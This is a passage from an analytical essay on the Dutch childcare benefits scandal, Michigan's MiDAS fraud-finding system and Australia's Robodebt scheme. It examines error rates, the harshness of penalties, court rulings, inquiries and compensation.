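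The developers built the model to find inaccurate applications, a much broader category than fraudulent ones. The tax authorities described its purpose as supervision, and a score that predicts mistakes could help identify parents who need help with a form. But the authorities responded to a high score by stopping payment and demanding evidence, which was far too harsh for a probable mistake, even if it might be reasonable for suspected fraud. The training examples recorded officials' decisions on earlier applications, so if officials had faulted honest parents over paperwork, the model would have learned to give similar parents high scores.

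### How much of the harm came from the model

Amnesty International published a press release and a full report on the scandal, and the report's description of the algorithm's role fits the evidence better. The press release, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), describes racial profiling in the algorithm's design and says that tens of thousands of people were falsely accused "as a result". The full report calls the algorithm "a small but important and underreported aspect" of the scandal and does not claim that it caused all the harm.

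Without the model, officials could still have investigated everyone who used a suspect agency, or searched their databases by nationality, since they did both themselves. The families they caught would have faced the same debts. The tougher policies had begun two years before the model. If the authorities had kept the model but dropped the harsh rules, a selected family would have kept its payments during the check and then repaid €192. Some people would still have been checked because they were not Dutch, which is a serious wrong in itself, but the check would not have bankrupted them.

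Discrimination and harshness multiply each other's effects, however, which makes it hard to attribute a family's loss to either one. A parent's expected debt is the chance of selection, times the chance that a reviewer finds a fault, times the amount officials then reclaim. Suppose reviewers find a fault in one of every three files they check, and being a foreigner raises the chance of selection from 2% to 4%. For a parent in the low-income family's position, the expected debt rises from about €77 to €154 under the all-or-nothing rule, and from €1.28 to €2.56 under a proportionate one. The model is equally biased in both cases, but the bias adds sixty times as much to a foreign parent's expected debt under the all-or-nothing rule.

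### Warnings, a reversal in court and two inquiries

Four public bodies, including the Court of Audit and the ombudsman, warned in 2016 and 2017 that the design of the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble. Sandra Palmen, a civil service lawyer who is now the state secretary in charge of compensating the parents, was among the officials who warned early about the injustice to them. Officials in 2013 might have sincerely believed that nearly everyone they pursued was guilty, but that defence is much weaker after 2017.

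In October 2019 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of the law and accepted that parents could keep benefit in proportion to the childcare costs they had paid. The court reinterpreted the existing law without needing Parliament to change it, so the harsh rule had been a choice for the court as well as for the tax authorities. Responsibility for that rule is hard to assign to one group, because legislators wrote a law that allowed it, officials enforced it with enthusiasm, and judges upheld it for years.

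Parliament appointed a committee of inquiry in July 2020. The committee reported in December that parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice", and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. The Data Protection Authority fined the tax authorities €2.75 million that year for how they had used applicants' nationality, and a further €3.7 million in 2022 over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. A second, broader parliamentary inquiry, into fraud policy and public services, concluded in 2024 that the government, parliament and the courts had all failed.

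The finance ministry held a "data vault" of sensitive documents and personal data that it had not shared with the second inquiry, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. Independent investigators were examining the matter in October 2026. Palmen said that parents should be told if the vault contained anything relevant to them.

### Compensation and its own errors

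The government promised every victim at least €30,000. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026) explains how officials calculate the payment. A parent gets material damages of 25% of the sum they lost, plus €500 for every half-year the problem lasted. If the low-income family's problem lasted eight years, they would get €2,880 and €8,000. Even with the original €11,520 added, the total would be only €22,400, so the family would get the €30,000 minimum.

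By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for compensation and officials had recognised 43,753 as victims. The average award was about €40,400. About 60% received no more than the minimum, while 1,864 received more than €90,000. In October 2026, NPO Radio 1 reported around 70,000 applicants, 44,000 recognised victims and a budget approaching €12 billion.

The state had spent about €6.9 billion on the whole operation by the end of 2025, according to Palmen's written answers to parliament in March 2026 (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026). Just over €1.7 billion of this was compensation from the two main rounds of assessment. The operation also includes debt relief, payments to children and former partners, local support and administration.

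These sums give a rough idea of what a false accusation eventually cost the state. The €6.9 billion works out at about €158,000 per recognised parent. If missing a fraud by the low-income family would have cost €11,520, the action threshold in money terms is 158,000/(158,000 + 11,520), or about 93%. Using only the average award of €40,400, it is about 78%. Neither figure properly measures the harm to families, and a large part of the bill reflects later political decisions. But on these rough figures, even officials who cared only about public spending should have been very sure of someone's guilt before demanding the money.

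The compensation scheme also missed some victims at first and reportedly paid many people who were not victims. Officials gave each applicant a quick test and then, in most cases, a full assessment. In the full assessment they recognised 14,805 parents whom they had not recognised in the quick test, about a third of all recognised victims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents, each of whom received €30,000 or more (Hart van Nederland, *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen*, 2026). Senior officials and politicians had ignored several internal warnings, and help for genuine victims was slower as a result.

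If the estimate of 20,000 is right, nearly half of the people officially counted as victims were not victims, and the ministry paid them at least €600 million. The ministry did not explicitly dispute the claim, but said it could not reach a sound conclusion without reassessing every file, which it does not plan to do. The cabinet will not ask for the money back. Some of the 14,805 people whom the quick test turned down may not have been victims either. The official total is also an uncertain measure of how many parents the authorities falsely accused, because it leaves out any victims who never applied.

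The redress scheme seems to have reversed the old priority, accepting many undeserved payments to avoid turning away a victim. This was understandable after what had happened, but it hurt people the state had ruined, because they shared a queue with people whose claims were weak. The scheme was also very slow. Courts set the compensation office 17,937 deadlines for deciding cases, and it missed 14,083 of them. While parents had once risked losing their whole benefit if they made a payment late, the office may have to pay them a penalty when it misses a deadline.

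The government wants to finish financial compensation by the end of 2027. In September 2026, the foundation that handles most claims for additional damage was completing about 300 a month and would need to complete at least 675 to keep the target within reach (Dagblad010, *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in*, 2026). In October, the government sent parliament a bill that would set clearer steps and deadlines for parents and local councils (Enneking, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*, 2026). By then, the operation was expected to miss its target. Palmen estimated that each year of delay would cost about €200 million (Dagblad010, *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel*, 2026).

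## Michigan's automated fraud findings, 2013 to 2024

From October 2013 until August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which ran the state's unemployment insurance, could find someone guilty of fraud, set a penalty and start collecting it without anyone opening the file, whereas the Dutch risk model only chose which files a civil servant should check. Michigan later reversed about 70% of the fraud findings it reviewed from that period.

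### Why Michigan automated its fraud findings

Michigan had good reason to worry about missed fraud. Unemployment there peaked at more than 15% after the 2008 financial crisis, and by 2010 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. Around this time, state auditors found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years, Carr reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. In 2011 the state cut unemployment benefits from 26 weeks to 20 and set aside money for fraud-detection software. The agency hired private companies to build MiDAS for more than $47 million. It also laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud, Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reports.

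The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* quotes a recommendation by CSG Government Solutions, one of the contractors, to use automation to "reverse the Agency culture" of reluctance to find fraud. Staff were reluctant because they thought a fraud finding was too harsh on claimants. The recommendation is unusually direct evidence that CSG wanted staff to give less weight to the harm of an accusation. But CSG gave no ratio for weighing that harm against missed fraud, and it may have believed that staff were letting off people who were plainly guilty.

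### From a wage mismatch to a seized tax refund

Khadija Cole drew unemployment benefits from March to June 2014. Employers reported wages to the agency by quarter, and MiDAS compared these reports with benefit records. Someone can earn wages in April and properly claim benefits in June, so the agency asked employers to break the wages down by week. If an employer did not, MiDAS divided the quarter's wages by 13 and treated the result as each week's earnings. (Australia's Robodebt scheme also relied on averaging.) The agency concluded that Cole had earned $733.45 and been overpaid $362 in each of 13 weeks. Cole later cited these identical figures as evidence of averaging.

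Averaging wages over a quarter can make an honest claim look false. Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 in early 2015 before his employer laid him off at the start of February. Spread over the quarter's 13 weeks, this came to $723.62 a week, including the weeks when he was out of work and claiming benefits. If he worked for five weeks, he earned about $1,881 in each of them and nothing in the other eight.

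MiDAS also flagged people whose account of losing their job differed from their employer's. Carmelita Colvin's employer reported that she had quit, and the agency demanded more than $13,000 from her. At a hearing in 2019, the employer admitted relying on what two other workers had said.

On 12 February 2015, MiDAS posted a questionnaire to Cole's online account and emailed her to check it. Such emails did not mention fraud. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen electronic messages and 14 if they used the post. Cole did not reply. She said she never received any of the messages, although someone was logging in to her account often. On 26 February the agency found that she had committed fraud.

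MiDAS treated a failure to reply as proof of an intentional lie. Federal monitors found that most of the intentional-misrepresentation cases they examined had been decided this way. Silence was very poor evidence of fraud, because MiDAS searched claims up to six years old and many of the people it wrote to had long since stopped checking their accounts. The agency also kept sending letters to addresses from which earlier ones had been returned. If, for example, 90% of fraudsters and 85% of honest people fail to reply, silence raises the probability of fraud from 10% to only 10.5%.

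Replying could also lead to a fraud finding. The form asked whether the person had intentionally given false information, and then why they believed they were entitled to benefits, with eight possible answers. Even if they answered no to the first question, MiDAS found intentional fraud if they chose "I needed the money" or said that someone else had filed or certified the claim. Most unemployed people need the money, so choosing that answer was not evidence of dishonesty.

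The penalty was four times the overpayment if the overpayment was $500 or more. Cole therefore owed $4,706 plus a penalty of $18,824, with interest at 1% a month. If an accused person did not protest within 30 days, the finding became final. MiDAS then sent a demand and intercepted tax refunds, and the agency took part of the person's wages if the refunds did not cover the debt. Payments to people still claiming could stop much earlier. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) explained that the system allowed a stop-payment flag when it received conflicting information.

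Brian Russell, an electrician, learned of the accusation against him only after the state had taken $11,000 from his tax refund. He called the agency repeatedly. Auditors found that about 90% of the more than 260,000 calls to its phone line in one month of 2014 went unanswered. When Russell finally got through, he learned that the 30-day deadline had passed. He went bankrupt, skipped some of his diabetes treatment and moved into a friend's basement before a judge dismissed the charge.

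### Records that MiDAS could not find

MiDAS accused some claimants of fraud even though they had already given the agency accurate information. One was Robert Kester, a landscaper who had correctly reported quitting his job in August 2013. In April 2014 a judge threw out the finding against him and blamed a "glitch" in the new system. A Detroit Free Press investigation, republished by Government Technology as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, found several such rulings from that spring and summer. The agency had apparently failed to import some records from its 30-year-old mainframe and lost others permanently. MiDAS also could not read faxed forms that staff had scanned into a separate filing system, so it treated at least one man's answers as missing.

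The same faults could cause overpayments. Gregory Saltzman forgot to register for work, which made him ineligible, but the agency kept paying him for months. It then accused him of fraud and added a penalty. The judge called the agency's evidence almost laughable, because failing to register doesn't improve anyone's chance of getting benefits.

### What the error rates measure

The best-known error rate, 93%, comes from the agency's first review, in 2016, of about 22,000 findings that MiDAS had made automatically. Michigan Public's *State review* reported at the time that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud in all. Some later accounts apply the rate to findings outside that sample. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft*, for example, applies it to more than 60,000 findings, including many that staff had helped make and that proved much more accurate.

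The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. The loss ratio in the last column is the lowest that would justify the accusations, assuming every reversed finding was a false accusation and every upheld one was correct.

| Findings reviewed | Number | Reversed | Minimum loss ratio |
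|---|---|---|---|
| Automated, first review, 2016 | about 22,000 | 93% | 13.3 |
| Automated, final figures, August 2017 | 40,195 | 85% | 5.7 |
| Some staff involvement, by May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% | 0.9 |
| Some staff involvement, final figures, August 2017 | 22,589 | 44% | 0.8 |
| All, final figures, August 2017 | 62,784 | 70% | 2.4 |

The 93% and 85% reversal rates are compatible. If the first 22,000 findings are all among the 40,195, the agency reversed about 75% of the other 18,000. The boundary between automated findings and those with staff involvement is less clear. In May 2017 the agency counted about 28,000 cases with staff involvement, but in August it counted only 22,589, although the total had grown. During a lawsuit, it estimated that about 14.8% of its findings had potentially come from what the plaintiffs called "auto-adjudication", but in August it attributed 64% to a computer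 program. Staff could handle almost any stage of a case, sometimes only by recording that no reply had come. Staff who decided cases themselves could also follow the same decision trees as MiDAS. A staff member's name on a file is therefore weak evidence that anyone considered whether the claimant had lied.

Counts of people also vary, probably because the federal court counted cases as individuals. It took the 67,740 entries in a state spreadsheet to be people, but the 62,784 reviewed cases and the 4,955 that the agency says were settled on appeal add up to 67,739. Those cases involved 49,910 people. Only about 7% of the findings had gone through an appeal, which supports Mashaw's warning about relying on appeals to find mistakes. People who did appeal faced a long wait. FOX 17 (2016) reported that the backlog of cases waiting for a judge had peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015.

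A person whose fraud finding was reversed could still owe money. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for the first 6,872 reversals in the group with staff involvement. In 72% of them, the original finding was based on averaged wages. Reviewers reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't, so some of the people cleared may have worked while claiming. In another 15%, the agency got new information by contacting the claimant, which it could have done before accusing anyone. Only 5% were reversed because the agency found that there had been no overpayment.

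In August the agency said that most people whose findings it reversed had received money they were not entitled to, but without intending fraud. If so, the 400% penalty was wrong, but they often did owe the original debt. This is hard to reconcile with the large share of cases that relied on averaged wages, because without weekly figures the agency couldn't prove an overpayment either. However, the May breakdown covers only about a sixth of all reversals.

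Upheld findings may still be wrong. Kristen Mendyk faced demands for more than $32,000. In bankruptcy, she admitted the alleged fraud and agreed to pay $6,793.70. Cole also admitted fraud in a bankruptcy settlement. Both may have been guilty, but an innocent person with that much debt would also have had a strong reason to settle.

### What the findings reveal about the weighting

If 7% of the people MiDAS flagged had committed fraud, accusing all of them makes sense only if a missed fraud is at least 13 times as bad as a false accusation. If 15% had, a missed fraud must be about six times as bad.

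The penalty makes these ratios look even worse. If each case involved $1,000 and 15% of the fraud findings were correct, the agency would demand nearly $23,000 in undeserved penalties for every $1,000 of real fraud it found, even if every innocent person owed the original $1,000.

The ratios use reversals as an imperfect measure of innocence. Reviewers overturned every finding that rested on a failure to reply, although some of the people who did not reply had surely committed fraud. Counting all of them as innocent gives the default rule a precision of zero, so no loss ratio could justify it. If one in five of the findings reversed in the first review was really fraud, precision rises from 7% to about 26%, and the minimum ratio falls from 13.3 to 2.9. The ratios are also averages over many rules. MiDAS may have been right quite often under some rules and almost never under the one that penalised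 people for needing money.

What officials believed also matters. Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became the agency's director in April 2014, testified that she knew of no real problems with the system. The official who led the project said he had looked into whether the agency was treating every overpayment as fraud and concluded that it wasn't. But Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the policy unit, testified that he had repeatedly advised against using the decision trees to find fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". The *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan notes that it is unclear whether he warned Moffett-Massey, her predecessor or both.

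When MiDAS started in October 2013, the agency could plausibly have made an honest mistake about the system's accuracy. That explanation is much less plausible after the spring of 2014, when judges were blaming the system by name and a check of a few hundred findings would have exposed the problem. The automatic findings continued for more than another year, until Moffett-Massey switched them off in August 2015 after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. The following month, when a federal official told her that an automated system is not allowed to make such findings, she replied that the agency had found no rule against it.

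### The penalty fund

Penalties and interest from people accused of fraud went into a special fund. It grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and the legislature took $10 million from it that year to help balance the state budget. A later budget was drawing $68 million from the fund, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan.

The fund makes false accusations profitable instead of costly for an agency that looks only at its own accounts. If the agency wrongly accuses someone of taking $1,000 and collects in full, it gains $5,000. Such an agency gains by accusing people however unlikely they are to be guilty. The Dutch recovery target had also rewarded taking money from innocent families, but Michigan's penalty multiplied the reward by up to five.

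This shows that there was an incentive, but not that anyone designed MiDAS to exploit it. Auditors had criticised the agency for leaving fraud penalties uncollected, so the fund would have grown under a fair system too. The agency refunded $20.8 million after its review, about a seventh of the fund's growth. It also collected nothing from many of the people it accused. Only 13% of the reversals it had made by May 2017 required a refund. Carr lists raising revenue among the state's aims for MiDAS, alongside efficiency and less fraud. Kohl goes further and treats the whole affair as the state enriching itself unlawfully, which describes the result better than it proves intent.

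### Three lawsuits

Claimants first sued state officials in federal court in April 2015, in *Zynda v. Arwood*. In the settlement of February 2017, the agency agreed to review its automated fraud findings, and it extended the review to its other fraud findings. The legislature changed the law that year to improve the notices, cut the maximum penalty from 400% to 100% of the overpayment and give people accused of fraud a right to free representation.

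In a second federal case, *Cahoo*, the plaintiffs sought damages from officials and contractors. The district judge found strong evidence that MiDAS's procedures failed "rudimentary due process requirements", but refused to let the plaintiffs represent everyone accused because MiDAS's faults had affected people differently. Some had received no notice, others had received a confusing one, and only some had their wages averaged.

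The federal appeals court had let the case go ahead in 2019, citing *Goldberg v. Kelly*, which requires the state to give people a hearing before it cuts off their benefits (Justia, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc*, 2019). In 2023 it gave the two remaining officials immunity because it found that no earlier case had clearly established what notice the state owes someone whose money it will take months or years later (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*). *Goldberg* protects people who are still receiving benefits, but the four remaining plaintiffs had all stopped receiving them before MiDAS accused them. MiDAS's search went back six years and covered many other people whose benefits had ended. Claims against two of the contractors were still pending.

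The third case went to the state courts. Grant Bauserman protested on time against a demand for $19,910, but the agency seized his tax refund before considering his evidence. It later declared its findings void and returned the money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices held that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their state constitutional rights, unless another adequate remedy exists. Two of the three dissenters thought that only the legislature could create such a claim. The third would have kept an older test that sometimes allows damages, but would have allowed none in this case. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, or roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees.

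That left out most of the people the agency had accused. Claimants had six months from the first seizure to give notice of a claim, and one of Bauserman's fellow plaintiffs had already lost his case because he missed the deadline. In March 2020 the University of Michigan's legal clinic testified that the state was still pursuing nearly 20,000 people over MiDAS findings. That is close to the roughly 18,700 findings the agency had upheld, so the number of false accusations among them depends on how reliable the agency's review was. Kohl wrote in 2024 that the agency was still taking wages and tax refunds from people who had missed the 30-day limit, including some who had never received the decision.

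By 2023 auditors were criticising the agency for the opposite error, including more than $245 million in pandemic payments to ineligible claims, according to Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023). Michigan changed its rules on appeals and on relief from repayment in July 2026, The Alpena News reported in *What you need to know about changes to unemployment law* (2026). That November the agency retired the online accounts to which MiDAS had posted its questionnaires and launched a replacement system, MiUI. Briscoe's *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (2026) reports that state officials want MiUI to automate standard procedures so staff can give more attention to complex claims. Federal guidance issued in 2023 bars states from using such systems to make automatic determinations unless a person reviews them.

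## Australia's Robodebt scheme, 2015 to 2026

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, a Federal Court judgment, Murphy (2021) wrote that between July 2015 and November 2019 the Australian government claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people by averaging their earnings, without a proper legal basis. The scheme, which critics called Robodebt, often averaged earnings over a whole year, whereas Michigan had averaged them over a quarter. The letters told people that they owed money and did not accuse them of fraud, but the government could add a 10% penalty that the law allowed only for people who had failed to report their income properly.

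### How a year's wages became a fortnightly debt

Benefits such as Newstart, for unemployed people, and Austudy, for students aged 25 or over, depended on how much a person earned each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the service through which the Department of Human Services paid benefits. Employers told the tax office how much they had paid each worker over the financial year, or over the part of it in which they said the person had worked for them. Human Services compared the two records and wrote to people whose figures did not match, asking them to explain online.

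The Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reproduces the overview from a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. According to the overview, if a person did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the tax figure, the system divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the employment period. It then treated the result as the person's actual income and recalculated the benefit. The employment period was often the entire year, even for people who had worked for only part of it.

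Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, the first half of the Australian financial year, then loses her job and spends the other half on benefit with no earnings. Her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight, so she correctly reports no income and gets the full amount. Her employer gives the whole year as her period of employment, as the tax office allows. The system then spreads the A$26,000 over 26 fortnights and credits her with A$1,000 in each one. Her false debt for the 13 fortnights on benefit is

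(A$1,000 − A$100) × 0.5 × 13 = A$5,850

The penalty adds another A$585.

Averaging can also create a debt for someone who receives benefit all year. Suppose the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and a casual worker earns A$2,000 in one fortnight and nothing in the next. Under the same rule, he loses the whole A$500 in the first fortnight and nothing in the second. Averaging treats him as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight, which reduces his benefit by A$450 each time. The total reduction is then A$900 instead of A$500, so he appears to owe A$400.

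The method was accurate only for people with steady earnings, and few recipients with income had them. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, analysed government data from 2010 to 2019 for the Royal Commission. The data covered five benefits, whose recipients made up about 91% of the people whose records Human Services reviewed between 2016 and 2019. He reports in Austaxpolicy that fewer than 3% of youth payment recipients with income had a stable income over the financial year. The share was about 5% on Newstart or Austudy and between 5% and 10% on parenting payments. Of those with variable incomes, more than 80% had periods when their earnings were more than A$200 a fortnight above or below their average.

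These percentages do not show how many people owed nothing, because someone with irregular earnings may also have under-reported them. Even then, averaging would usually get the size of the debt wrong.

### What Human Services stopped checking

Human Services had compared benefit and tax records for years before Robodebt. Officers used to pick out the files with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment, then look into each one.

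| | Earlier reviews | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Use of tax data | A reason to open the file | The main evidence of income, even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it |
| Who had to find the details | Officers, who could require them from employers | Recipients |
| Averaging | In limited cases, often with the recipient's agreement | Automatic if the recipient did not supply acceptable information |
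| Number of cases | About 20,000 a year | 866,857 planned for three past financial years |

The plan covered about 289,000 cases for each financial year, more than 14 times as many as officers had been reviewing. Officers had already examined the most promising files from those years, and the Royal Commission thought they had probably found most of the overpaid money. The remaining cases were therefore weaker on average. Weaker cases need more evidence to reach the same threshold for action, but Human Services collected less evidence per case.

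Recipients had to find payslips that were up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. Staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters because the savings depended on people using the website. They also sent letters to the last address on file, so former recipients who had moved might never see them.

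Only about 40% of people made contact in trials in 2015. The Royal Commission concluded that, on these results, 60% of the planned reviews would end in debts that were probably inaccurate, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Human Services still launched the full online system in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 letters a week. By 27 January 2017, it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had put through the system.

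Replying did not always help. People who logged on and confirmed a correct annual total got no warning that the system would then average it. The woman in the example could have incurred the A$5,850 debt by truthfully confirming that she had earned A$26,000.

Human Services called the 10% penalty a "recovery fee". To charge it, the department needed proof that the person had broken a duty to report income, but the Royal Commission found no sign that anyone had asked whether an averaged figure could prove this. If current recipients made no repayment arrangement within 28 days, the department began deducting the money from their payments. Former recipients could face debt collectors and lose their tax refunds, and some feared an order banning them from leaving the country.

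### Deanna Amato's debt

In 2017 Human Services put staff back into parts of the process, but the staff still had to use averages. Deanna Amato worked at a café and began studying full-time in February 2012. The Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) sets out how Human Services later calculated her debt. The department divided her annual earnings of A$24,811 by 366 days and multiplied the result by 14, which gave A$949.05 a fortnight. It used this figure in place of the income she had reported between March and June 2012, concluded that it had overpaid her by A$2,924.28, and demanded A$3,215.38 including the penalty.

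The letters went to a house she had left in 2014. In February 2018, compliance staff left her voicemails on two consecutive days. Less than an hour after the second, they decided that she owed the debt. Under their instructions, they could use the averaged tax figure as evidence of her income, but could use the fortnightly figures she had reported at the time only if they could verify them in a conversation with her.

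In September 2018 the government took her entire tax refund, A$1,709.87. She first heard of the debt from her accountant the following January. When she rang about it, an officer checked the calculation and found that it included a fortnight for which she had received no benefit. The officer removed that fortnight but kept the averaging, and the debt fell only to A$2,504.42.

Amato sued in June 2019. The next month Human Services used its legal powers to ask her employer and her bank for records, which it could have done before accusing her. Both replied within two weeks. The records showed that the department had overpaid her by A$1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by a total of A$486.64 in two others.

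### Savings promised before the first trial

The coalition government elected in 2013 made controlling the budget a priority. In January 2015 Scott Morrison, the new social services minister, said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". In that year's budget, the government promised to save A$1.7 billion over five years through a package of welfare measures, most of it from Robodebt. The Cabinet proposal included a forecast of A$1.1 billion in gross savings from the 866,857 reviews, or about A$1,270 each. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal in March 2015, a month before the first trial began.

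Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit law and policy, had already advised in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with legislation that based entitlement on actual fortnightly income. The department's policy staff had also warned that the resulting debts might be wrong. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the scheme would need a change in the law, and Morrison agreed that they should work on one.

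Eleven days later, officials had a draft Cabinet proposal stating that no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that officials would assess income the same way as before. The Royal Commission pointed out that the necessary law would have had to change the rules for benefits people had received years earlier. Parliament and the public would certainly have objected.

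### The 20% figure

By January 2017 newspapers were running many stories about people who disputed their debts. Christian Porter, by then the social services minister, called the scheme a success. In *Centrelink Debt*, he reported 169,000 completed reviews, A$300 million in debts and a target of A$4 billion over four years. He said that 80% of the reviews had led to a debt and that people in the other 20% had generally settled the matter by giving information online. The opposition called the 20% an error rate. Alan Tudge, the human services minister, replied that it was "the system working as intended", according to SBS's *Centrelink system is working*.

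We can't tell from either description how many of the debts were false. The 20% figure included only people who had cleared themselves before Human Services demanded repayment, so it left out everyone who received a false debt. Martin (2017) made this point and argued that the computer's initial assessments could be wrong more than 90% of the time. His newspaper group had asked the minister's office how many people objected to those assessments but had received no answer three weeks later.

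A rough calculation gives a much lower estimate. Suppose that of every 100 people, 60 did not reply, as in the trials, 20 explained the mismatch, and all but those 20 received debts. Half of the 40 who replied would have cleared themselves. If the 60 who did not reply were just as likely to owe nothing, 30 of the 80 debts would be false. Raising all 80 would make sense if missing an overpayment were at least 0.6 times as bad as making a false accusation. But the calculation assumes that every debt raised against someone who replied was correct, even if that person had only confirmed their annual earnings.

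At the other extreme, if an averaged debt was right only for people with stable incomes, and they made up 5% of the total, the minimum loss ratio would be 19. The revealed weighting could lie anywhere in this range, because when people did not reply, Human Services raised debts against them without finding out what they had earned.

Porter also cited a complaint rate of 0.16%, which means little if many people had not seen the letters. His better argument was that recipients had always been responsible for giving the government accurate information. This was true of their fortnightly reports, but Amato had reported her earnings almost perfectly. Robodebt required people to prove years later that their reports had been right, and treated a missing payslip as evidence against them.

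According to Self Employed Australia's extracts, the Royal Commission later found that Tudge had known the scheme was issuing inaccurate debt notices, including notices based on averaging. The extracts also show that senior managers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the savings achieved, so false debts could count as successes, as they had counted towards the Dutch recovery target.

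### The ombudsman and the tribunal

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, examined the scheme in early 2017. Social Services gave the Ombudsman's office a new opinion in which one of the department's own lawyers accepted averaging as a last resort but cited no legislation or case law. The department withheld the 2014 advice until the office pressed for it. Officials then said that Human Services had changed the scheme since that advice to let people correct the tax data, but this had been part of the plan from the start.

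In April the Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the information available to it. For someone who had not replied, that information was an annual income total, which cannot show whether a debt that depends on fortnightly income is accurate. Ministers and officials nevertheless used the report to defend the scheme.

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal heard recipients' appeals. In March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that raising debts by automated averaging was unlawful, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. By the end of May the tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 cases, Murphy found. Human Services complied with the tribunal's orders in each case and did not appeal, but it went on averaging other people's earnings. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other recipients had little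 chance of hearing about them.

Human Services had an incentive to avoid an appeal. The average unlawful debt was about A$4,100, so giving up 29 of them would have cost roughly A$120,000, whereas a ruling on appeal could have ended the scheme. Human Services faced a similar choice in 2019, after another recipient, Madeleine Masterton, sued. Government lawyers said it could defend averaging in the Federal Court or recalculate her debt as zero and hope the case would end, and it chose to recalculate.

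In August 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, also warned Social Services in draft advice that averaging tax data to determine a person's entitlement was not permissible. Nobody asked the firm to finish the advice or acted on it.

### Why the Amato case ended averaging

The lawyers in Masterton's case persuaded Human Services to ask the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, for an opinion. In September 2019 he advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the same period. By then Human Services had refunded Amato's money and waived the remaining A$1.48, but her case was still going.

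The government decided to concede the case. On 19 November the minister for government services announced that the government would stop raising debts solely from averaged tax data. Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful* (2019) quotes an email telling staff that they would now need additional proof. On 27 November the Federal Court made orders in Amato's favour, with the government's agreement. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court* reports that the judge found "no probative material" to support the assumption that Amato had earned the same amount each fortnight. The government also accepted that the penalty and the seizure of her tax refund had been unlawful.

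The scheme depended on deciding against recipients who did not reply, and the concession removed that default. When Amato did not reply, officials still had only the annual total they had started with, and they could not tell from her silence when she had earned it.

### Refunds and the first settlement

In 2020 the government promised to refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 people, or nearly A$2,000 each. Almost nine in ten people with unlawful debts had paid something. These payments, like the bankruptcy settlements in Michigan, are a reason to doubt that paying a debt shows it is genuine.

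Some of the 433,000 people had probably received too much benefit, but the government could not use an average to prove how much. The class action also included about 202,000 people whose debts did not come from averaging. Officials had mostly calculated those debts from payslips, bank statements and other information the recipients provided. Murphy thought their claims would probably fail, and they received nothing from the settlement he approved in June 2021.

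That settlement was for A$112 million, including legal costs, and mainly compensated people for the time the government had held their money. Murphy called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration", but he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known it was unlawful. He wrote that a blunder is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

### The Royal Commission and the six referrals

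The Royal Commission had much more evidence when it reported in July 2023, including the 2014 advice and the messages officials had exchanged about it. It found that officials had been dishonest and had colluded to hide that the scheme had no legal basis. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also knew of several people who had died by suicide after the government claimed they owed money. Their deaths had not led either department to review the scheme as a whole.

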